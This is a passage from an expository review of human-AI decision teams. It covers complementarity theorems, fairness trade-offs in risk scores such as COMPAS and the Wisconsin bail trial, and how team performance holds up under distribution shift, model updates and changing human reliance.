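Better training would not remove every obstacle. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) consider team members who are perfectly calibrated. For example, of all the scans to which a clinician gives a 90% chance of cancer, exactly 90% show cancer. A fixed rule turns the members' probabilities into a yes or no, perhaps by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident. They prove that any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate member must, in effect, always follow the same member.

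Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as covering rules based on overall accuracy, but it covers more than that, because the rule can use each member's probability for each case. A small example shows why even this isn't enough. Two hospitals each have 20 scans, and the clinician and the AI give the same estimates in both:

| Clinician's estimate | AI's estimate | Scans | Cancers, hospital A | Cancers, hospital B |
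|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The clinician and the AI are each calibrated in both hospitals, and each alone would get 15 scans right. Averaging their estimates gets 16 right in hospital A and 14 in hospital B. The hospitals differ only in what happens when the clinician and the AI disagree, which can't be learned from either one's own track record.

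The theorem rules out a guarantee of complementarity in every possible setting, but it does not imply that complementarity is impossible, or even rare. There is an exception for a calibrated member who is completely certain, since no further information could change that member's answer. Peng and colleagues give the example of automated line calls in tennis. Even 95% confidence would not be enough. Otherwise, a team needs some reason to think that its members err independently, or past cases showing which of them was right when they disagreed.

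### Overlapping information and shared errors

People may also misjudge how much an AI's advice adds to what they know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a person and an AI that each see part of the available evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each of them is but treats the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence. For example, a physician who has seen an abnormal blood test might become more confident when the AI flags the patient, even though the AI did so because of the same test.

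The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is higher when the information tracks the truth more closely. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* that of the person's evidence and *a* that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)

AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *a*)

team: 1 / *T* + 2λ*a* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

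The last term is the penalty for overlap. If all three precisions are 1, the person and the AI each have a loss of 0.50. The team's loss is 0.44 when half of the AI's evidence is redundant and 0.50 when three-quarters of it is. Keeping *p* and *h* at 1 and varying the AI gives the range in which the team beats both members:

| Overlap | AI precision at which the team passes |
|---|---|
| 25% | Below 2.56 |
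| 50% | Below 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 to 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | None |

A person who correctly allowed for the overlap would always do better with the AI's advice than either the person or the AI alone, as long as the advice contained something new. In this model, full automation outperforms the team only because people misuse advice, and it eventually will if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

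The model's numbers are illustrative, since the paper leaves measuring overlap in real tasks to future work. Double-counting may also not be the main mistake. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

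Even a fully rational person can struggle if they don't know how good the AI is. A forecaster can compare an AI's forecasts with their own, but has to wait for events to learn which were right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines when a forecaster in this position can find a rule that never does worse than ignoring the AI and sometimes does better. Such a rule always exists if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the forecaster's. The forecaster adjusts slightly towards the part of the AI's forecast that their own doesn't already predict. As the errors become more alike, the safe adjustment shrinks and can disappear.

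The researchers compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, a 2025 model. On a benchmark of questions about future events, the correlation between their errors was 0.96, where 1 means the errors move exactly together. Adding GPT-5's forecasts by the safe rule left the average squared error at 0.154, the same as for people's statistically recalibrated forecasts. For predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and the rule reduced the error by about 3%. Telling GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer made that correlation negative and roughly doubled the improvement, but this was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task that reversed the sign. Newer models may make different errors, but greater accuracy alone would not make their errors less like people's.

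### From a failed test to dropping a member

A failed test does not show which member to drop. In the hotel-review experiment, the team's accuracy was 69%. Dropping the person would have raised it to 73%, while dropping the AI would have lowered it to 55%. If the person is the better member, a failure means that the AI adds nothing to accuracy under that protocol. The AI might still be worth keeping if it saves time, but that has to be tested separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies that measured time and found no overall saving.

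Dropping either member also makes sense only if no better protocol is available. Most of the failures occurred when people saw an AI's answer before deciding. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often beats both. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combining diagnoses from physicians and language models this way was more accurate than using either group alone. That protocol can require several physicians per case, so it may be too expensive for routine use, but its success shows that a team that fails under one protocol may pass under another.

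A hospital or a fact-checking service could also divide the cases between people and AI. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found lets the AI decide when it is confident and gives the uncertain cases to people, who also see its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that, unless people's mistakes in using AI can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Both results are evidence against the usual kind of team, but neither supports giving the whole task to people alone or to AI alone.

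To replace the person altogether, the AI also has to be more accurate on the cases it will actually meet. Experiments may not show this, because experimenters often choose their cases, as Bansal and colleagues did when they removed ambiguous reviews. Meehl's classic example of a case that a formula would miss is a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. Such cases are uncommon, so they barely affect average accuracy, but getting them wrong can be harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it can be worth keeping people who prevent rare, very damaging errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. Whether people do prevent these errors needs to be measured for each team, because people who often overrule a good AI may introduce serious errors of their own.

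Someone must also be able to answer for the decisions. Ferrario and colleagues point out that research on complementarity excludes full automation from the start because it studies settings in which people remain accountable for the final decision. If the law requires a clinician to decide, the AI cannot be used alone, and the useful comparison is between the clinician with and without the AI. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), however, a person's presence does not ensure good decisions, and designers have to guard against known failures, such as people giving up a correct answer because the AI disagrees.

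### When accuracy is all that matters

Some tasks meet these conditions. Suppose a website wants to remove fake reviews, every mistake does about the same harm, and the website can correct mistakes later. If the figures from the hotel-review experiment held for its reviews, having people make the final decision would add 400 errors per 10,000 reviews, and the website would also have to pay them. Keeping people in that role would be hard to defend, and Grove and Meehl's rule would favour using the AI alone even if the two approaches were equally accurate.

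Some evidence suggests that medical diagnosis is moving in this direction. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model didn't make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, although the model alone outperformed the physicians. It also cites a study by McDuff and colleagues in which a model did improve physicians' diagnoses. Wang and colleagues found that physicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, but consider the clinical evidence highly uncertain.

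AI systems have also improved since many of these experiments. If people use them no better than before, more teams will fail the test because the AI alone is more accurate, and the argument for automation will apply to more tasks. But full automation is not always the most accurate option. When researchers compared the results of different policies in the fact-checking experiment, the best policy left the uncertain claims to people.

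## Fairness: how a team's errors fall on different groups

A website can restore a review it wrongly removed, but a mistake at a bail hearing may keep someone in jail who would have caused no trouble if released. It matters whether such mistakes fall mainly on one racial group.

### Ways of comparing groups

Researchers often compare a team's error rates across groups. When a team predicts whether defendants will reoffend, its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it labelled high-risk. Its false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it labelled low-risk. A team has equal error rates if each rate is the same for every group.

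Researchers also check whether a risk score is calibrated within each group, meaning that in every group, 70% of defendants with a score of 70% reoffend. Without calibration, a judge would have a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

Worst-group loss is the team's loss on whichever group it serves worst. A developer can improve it only by helping that group, but could equalise error rates by making the team worse for everyone else. Some researchers also use statistical parity, which requires the team to label the same share of each group high-risk. This may suit hiring or admissions, but it is hard to justify for predicting crime if the groups reoffend at different rates.

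These measures can conflict, as they did in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined records from Broward County, Florida, and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that ProPublica's followed from Northpointe's.

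### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict comes from differences in the base rate, which is the share of a group who reoffend. In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The invented example below uses similar rates for two groups of 1,000 people. Its risk score has only two values, 70% (high) and 20% (low).

| | Group A | Group B |
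|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| High-risk label | 600 | 400 |
| Reoffenders among them | 420 (70%) | 280 (70%) |
| Low-risk label | 400 | 600 |
| Reoffenders among them | 80 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 500 (16%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but non-reoffenders in group A are almost twice as likely as those in group B to get the high-risk label. In both groups, three in ten people with that label don't reoffend, but group A has more people with the label.

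Chouldechova expresses this relationship as an equation. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR and FNR the two error rates, and PPV the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. A developer could equalise the error rates instead, usually with some loss of accuracy, but a high-risk label would then indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group. If group B had group A's error rates of 36% and 16%, 61% of its members labelled high-risk would reoffend, compared with 70% in group A.

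Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take any value. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for reoffenders, and equal average scores across groups for non-reoffenders. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

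A little algebra shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If reoffenders average *x* and non-reoffenders average *y*, then:

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, so *y* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. In the invented example, non-reoffenders average 38% in group A and 30% in group B.

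Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any scores, including those people assign, so asking a judge to review the tool's scores doesn't remove the conflict. A judge who knows something the tool does not might improve the predictions and so reduce the conflict.

How much each error matters depends on what the court does with the label. Suppose a high-risk label raises a sentence from one year to three. In the example, non-reoffenders in group A would then serve nearly four months longer on average than non-reoffenders in group B. If the label brought extra support instead, group B would have more reason to complain, because the score misses more of that group's reoffenders.

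### When the average improves and a group loses

Even a team that beats both its members can leave some people worse off. Donahue and colleagues show this with the doctor and algorithm whose team achieved complementarity. Suppose that the two kinds of record in their example belong to younger and older patients:

| Loss | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
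| Older patients | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Worst-group loss | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The team has the lowest average loss, the smallest gap and the lowest worst-group loss. But the older patients' loss has risen from 0.35 to 0.46, because the doctor still gives the algorithm some weight on their records.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a team with complementarity can't lower the loss of every group compared with the person alone. They assume that the team's loss on each group depends only on the person's and the AI's losses on that group, and is never lower than both or higher than both. For the team to beat the AI on average, the person must do better than the AI on at least one group. On that group, the team can at best match the person.

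In the paper's introduction, Donahue and colleagues make the stronger claim that at least one group does worse than it would under the person alone. This is true unless the team follows the person completely wherever the person is better. A doctor who always followed the more accurate of the two, their own judgment or the algorithm, would harm no group. The younger patients' loss would fall to 0.20, the older patients' would stay at 0.35, and the average would be 0.275. Donahue and colleagues consider this ideal unrealistic, since people rarely know exactly when to trust an algorithm.

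The theorem also applies only indirectly to race or age, because its groups are kinds of case on which each member has a uniform loss, and a real demographic group usually contains several kinds. If 80% of older patients' records were of the kind the doctor reads well and the rest were of the other kind, their average loss would fall from 0.51 with the doctor alone to about 0.46 with the team. With these numbers, a demographic group is worse off with the team only if more than about 87% of its records are of the kind the doctor reads well. A team can also do better than both members on a group by correcting mistakes that they share, which breaks the second assumption. A hospital therefore has to measure each group's loss with and without the AI to find out whether any group is worse off.

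Donahue and colleagues also give a condition under which the team's gap between groups can't exceed the larger of its members' gaps. The condition is that, of the two groups on which the team's loss is highest and lowest, the person is at least as good as the AI on one and the AI is at least as good as the person on the other.

With only two groups, any team that achieves complementarity under their assumptions meets this condition, because each member must be better on one group. With three groups, a team that achieves complementarity may not meet it. In another of their examples, the algorithm has a lower error than the person both on the group where the team does worst (0.85 against 0.95) and on the group where it does best (0.02 against 0.95). The team beats both members on average, but its gap between groups is 0.845, compared with 0.80 for the person and 0.83 for the algorithm.

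Even when the condition holds, the gap can become much larger for a hospital that currently relies on clinicians alone. If the clinicians' gap is 0.1 and the AI's is 0.6, the team's gap could be as high as 0.6.

### How people use risk scores

In this model, a group's outcomes depend on how much weight the person gives the AI on that group's cases. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people use the same risk score differently for black and white defendants. They trained a risk-scoring model on data about US defendants whom courts had released before trial, without using race or gender as inputs, and found that its scores were well calibrated.

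In June 2018, 554 online participants each read 25 defendants' profiles and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested or miss a court date if released. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score. All participants saw each defendant's race and gender, because judges would know them too.

Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates towards it. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40%, the score was 60%, and people who saw it answered 50%, its influence was one-half. When the score suggested a higher risk, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score for black defendants. Their opinions about the score's fairness were unrelated to its actual fairness.

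Removing race from the model and calibrating its scores therefore did not stop people from using those scores unequally. The participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently, but the experiment shows why testing the model alone is not enough. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) developed this line of work into three principles for evaluating such teams.

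Real courts may respond less to scores than these participants did. Green and Chen describe an evaluation of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consult a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level. The evaluation found no effect on racial disparities. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence in *Man and machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

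### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Error rates are hard to measure in a real court because some outcomes are missing. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It prevents them from calculating the judge's false positive rate, overall or for one group.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2020) presents a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that partly solves this problem. A judge decided whether to release people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to require cash bail. In about half the cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. The assessment uses age and criminal history but not race or gender,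 and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial:

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and tool disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

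The judge agreed with the tool somewhat more often after seeing its recommendation, but required bail about as often as before.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to test whether the judge's decisions improved. Random assignment should give both sets of cases about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge gives more of these people a signature bond in one set, the judge must have wrongly required bail from fewer of them. Comparing the two sets therefore shows how the judge's errors changed, even though nobody can calculate the full error rate for either set.

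The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Always following the tool would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. The tool tended to recommend bail for more people who would not have committed a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of their method.

Researchers could make the same comparison within each racial group to see whether a tool changes how many people in that group a judge wrongly requires to pay bail. But Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the trial's design could distort its estimates. The trial had only one judge, who saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might largely ignore a tool that is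 available in only half of cases, but rely on it more if it were always available.

Raji and Liu used the trial's data to simulate judges who behave this way. In one version, two judges each saw the assessment in half of their cases. In another, one judge always saw it and the other never did. The assessment's estimated effect on decisions differed between the two designs by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but differed little for white men.

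The simulation assumes that judges respond more to a tool the more often they see it, but it doesn't show that the Dane County judge did. If judges instead tire of high-risk warnings as they receive more, the original design would overestimate the tool's effect rather than underestimating it. A trial that assigned the tool to only some judges could avoid the problem, but it would need many judges.

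### Warning people about an AI's bias

If people apply an AI's advice unequally, it might help to show them how biased the AI is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 non-experts in the United States who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted real criminal histories so that neither race nor sex was related to reoffending.

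Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations, which were right half the time, and the charts. For each participant, they measured the difference in accuracy between black and white candidates, and between men and women:

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
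|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people's decisions significantly fairer. However, the last row, which is not from their paper, suggests another reason for the result. It gives the average gap for unbiased participants who are right 60% of the time.

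An unbiased person who judges four black candidates and four white candidates will often get three of one group right and two of the other, a gap of 25 points. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so these chance gaps don't cancel out when averaged over participants. Chance gaps shrink as people make more decisions, and the gaps in the experiment are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. Even so, the results are weak evidence that the explanations reduced bias, or that these participants were biased to begin with. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would be a much better test.

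The explanations also made the system harder to use. Participants rated its usability at 65 out of 100 with the charts, 73 with the recommendations alone and 76 without any AI.

### Who chooses the measure

The measures conflict, so someone has to choose between them, and they can't settle it with mathematics alone. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. AI developers and regulators usually make that choice. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, instead asked 18 people without AI training to write their own fairness criteria for a model that rates people's credit.

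Participants first looked at the information the model used and described what fairness meant to them. A researcher then explained some common measures and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. Of the 47 criteria the participants produced, 15 used a standard measure unchanged, 8 combined several, and 6 used new formulas for comparing outcomes.

The other 18 criteria, written by 12 participants, concerned procedure, meaning how the model reaches its decisions. Ten of these would keep certain information out of the model. One participant, for example, would exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant has a telephone. The other 8 criteria specified how heavily to weigh different facts, such as by giving credit history the most weight.

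Participants also wanted to protect groups that experts often overlook. Of the 15 criteria that used a standard measure unchanged, only 2 concerned age or gender. One of the other 13 required that unskilled workers with good credit have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else with good credit. Another participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although credit-rating researchers typically protect only the young.

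The study had 18 participants and one task, so it can't show how common these views are. Participants had also just seen a list of the model's features, which may have encouraged them to write criteria about features. Still, the results suggest that comparing error rates would miss much of what people affected by a decision care about.

Procedural criteria are harder to apply to a team than to a model. A developer can remove gender from a model and check that it is gone, but a loan officer who meets the applicant will still know it. Green and Chen's participants also knew each defendant's race, even though the model did not use it. A bank could hide the applicant's name and photograph from the officer. Otherwise, it would have to compare the team's decisions across groups to find out whether the officer is treating them differently.

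People's views of a gap may also depend on what they think caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate the fairness of imaginary cancer-detection models for two races. If models trained separately on each race were equally accurate, or if their accuracy was unknown, participants preferred a joint model that was equally accurate for both races. If the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the joint model to keep that difference.

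In one question, the separate models for two races were right 88% and 78% of the time. Participants rated three joint models, one that was right 88% of the time for both races, one that was right 83% for both, and one that matched the separate models at 88% and 78%. The third model is no more accurate than the first for either race, so a high fairness rating would not be a good reason to use it. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, student dormitories and data-science groups, and patients might answer differently.

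Tong and colleagues note a similar disagreement about base rates in criminal justice. Some people think different rearrest rates reflect real differences in behaviour, while others attribute them partly to how the police treat each group. This affects the choice of measure because both calibration and error rates treat the recorded outcome as the true one. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score calibrated to arrest records will overstate that group's risk of committing crimes. A judge who corrected for this could make the team's decisions fairer but less accurate as measured against those records.

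## Robustness: whether a team's performance lasts

A team that is accurate and fair this year may not stay that way as its patients, software and staff change. A team is robust if its loss stays low through such changes. Ferrario and colleagues observe that current definitions of complementarity do not specify how well a result must hold up over time.

### What can change after a test

| What changes | Example | What to measure |
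|---|---|---|
| The cases | A clinic begins to see younger patients | Loss on the new kind of case, and loss at the worst site |
| The AI model | The developer releases a new version | Loss before and after the update, and errors that the old version did not make |
| The person's habits | A clinician checks less after months of good advice | Variation between users, and results over successive periods |
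| The AI's error rate | A faulty data feed makes the AI wrong more often | How far the team's accuracy falls, and how much of it returns |

Worst-site loss works like worst-group loss. If a team's loss is 0.04 at two hospitals and 0.16 at a third, the average is 0.08, but patients at the third hospital face twice that. Variation between users matters too, because a good average may combine careful clinicians with some who accept everything the AI proposes. If the AI is a language model that can answer the same question differently each time, researchers also need to repeat the test to see how much the result varies.

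A hospital can check whether complementarity lasts by repeating the relative accuracy test every few months. Ferrario and colleagues count past passes of the test as evidence of reliability, but as weaker evidence if the results don't hold for new cases or a new model. Their checklist for reporting on a team covers version records, the events that trigger a new evaluation, and how users hear about changes.

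A team can start passing the test of relative accuracy because its AI has got worse. Suppose a clinician working alone is right 74% of the time. The AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, and the team's falls from 88% to 76%. The team failed the test before because it was less accurate than the AI alone. It passes now because it is more accurate than either the clinician or the AI alone, although it makes twice as many errors as before. A hospital that repeats the test should therefore track the team's loss as well as whether it passes.

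### Unfamiliar cases

Experimenters usually test an AI on cases drawn at random from the same data they used to train it. This favours the AI, because real cases often differ from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) suggested that this advantage might help explain why teams rarely beat the AI alone. They expected people to contribute more on cases unlike those the AI had learned from.

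They trained two models on defendants aged about 25 or over. One predicted who would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other predicted who would reoffend. A third model learned to identify people's professions from their longer online biographies. In each task, 1,296 participants judged 10 familiar cases and 10 unfamiliar ones, which were younger defendants or shorter biographies. Without any help, people and the AI had these accuracies:

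| Task | Person, familiar | AI, familiar | Person, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, the AI alone beat the teams in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and for defendants the teams did about as well as the AI. But no team was significantly better than the AI, and much of the gap closed because the AI became less accurate. Guessing would be right half the time on the defendants, so matching an AI that is right 55% of the time is not much of an achievement. Liu and colleagues also divided the cases so that the AI's accuracy would drop sharply, and shifts in everyday use may be milder.

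There was some sign that people protect against the AI's errors. Their answers matched the AI's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones, but the biographies did not show this pattern.

More recent evidence from medicine suggests that seeing the AI's answer can remove this protection. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists reviewed 115 cases with an AI's help. They missed the diagnosis 35 times, and in 19 of those the AI was wrong too. The AI-induced errors came from only six cases, which had features such as artefacts on the slide or an invasive cancer beneath a normal-looking surface. When pathologists reviewed the slides unaided, they recognised the cancer in four of the six. The AI's confidence was low on all six, so withholding its answer in such cases might have prevented some of these errors.

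### How a better model can make a worse team

An update can hurt a team even if it makes the AI more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The AI is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients.

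Some invented numbers show what could happen. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half of them elderly, and that the doctor working alone would misjudge 30 in each half. The doctor follows the AI for elderly patients and ignores it for the others, both before and after the update:

| Errors | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI, elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| AI, younger patients | 50 | 0 |
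| AI, total | 50 | 20 |
| Doctor alone, total | 60 | 60 |
| Team, total | 30 | 50 |

With the new version, the AI makes 30 fewer errors but the team makes 20 more. The team now fails the relative accuracy test it passed with the old version.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's correct answers with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

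A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors, and 0 means that the new version gets wrong everything the old one got right. In the example, the old version is right about 950 patients and the new one is still right about 930 of them, so the score is 0.98. The update still harmed the team, because all 20 new errors concerned patients for whom the doctor had stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also define an update as compatible with a particular user only if it adds no errors where that user trusts the AI, so this update is incompatible with the doctor.

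In an online game designed to test the effect of updates, paid participants inspected 150 objects for defects. For each object, they could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. The AI was initially 80% accurate and made its mistakes on a particular kind of object, such as blue squares, so participants could learn when to trust it.

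A player who had learned this perfectly would earn $3.20 per 100 objects. Halfway through, some players received an updated AI that was right 85% of the time. If all its errors were on objects that the player had learned to trust it on, and the player didn't adapt, earnings would fall to 20 cents per 100 objects. The players did adapt, but those whose AI made new kinds of error still scored lower than players who received no update. Players whose update only removed errors scored higher. Doctors would probably take longer to relearn, because they don't usually see the result of each decision immediately, as the players did.

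Ordinary training does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second version always performed better, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Updates to a mature product may change the model less, since few involve 25 times as much data.

Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training:

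training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. Compatibility could be increased somewhat with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a real loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) improved this trade-off by tailoring updates to each user, although the benefit varied widely between users.

A simpler measure is to tell people what has changed, since they may not notice otherwise. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that even a brief notice of an update can help repair trust after failures.

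### When habits and error rates change

People's habits can change even if the AI stays the same. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then letting it work unchecked once it seemed to be doing well. This saves time while the AI remains reliable, but it leaves the user poorly prepared if the AI gets worse.

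People may also follow an AI less after seeing it make mistakes, one of the reactions that Raji and Liu model. A trial with a very accurate AI may therefore not show how people would use a less accurate one.

Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes testing this directly by making the AI worse partway through an experiment. The paper reanalyses five public data sets, including one in which 100 people chose chess moves over 30 rounds. For one group, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after round 20:

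| Rounds | Good final moves | Share of earlier performance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 69.6% | 100% |
| 21 to 25 | 20.8% | 30% |
| 26 to 30 | 32.8% | 47% |

On average across the last two rows, players kept about 39% of their earlier performance. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get worse in the same way, so the bad advice caused the drop. Players had begun to adapt by the last five rounds, but only 8% of those with an adequate earlier score were back to at least 90% of it. The change was extreme, and ten rounds gave them little time to recover. A gradual decline might do less damage at first but be harder to notice.

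Even regular feedback may not change what people say they expect from an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. In 67.3% of cases, they left their estimate unchanged. They may still have learned something in these cases, but rounded their answers or changed their minds too slightly to report it.

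### Physicians and a mistaken classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong when they saw evidence of it. Across two experiments, 223 physicians treated fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each class from 0 to 100.

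The classification was meaningless, because both classes responded to the drug in the same way. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Gave the drug, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Gave the drug, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
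| Effect size | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Effect size | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Correct rating for both classes | 50 | 0 |

Like Hedges' g, the effect sizes are in standard deviations, in this case the standard deviation of the differences between each physician's two figures. All four are substantial. In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from about ten more patients in the "low sensitivity" class than in the other class, which would mean about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients. In the second, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of all patients and rated it moderately effective.

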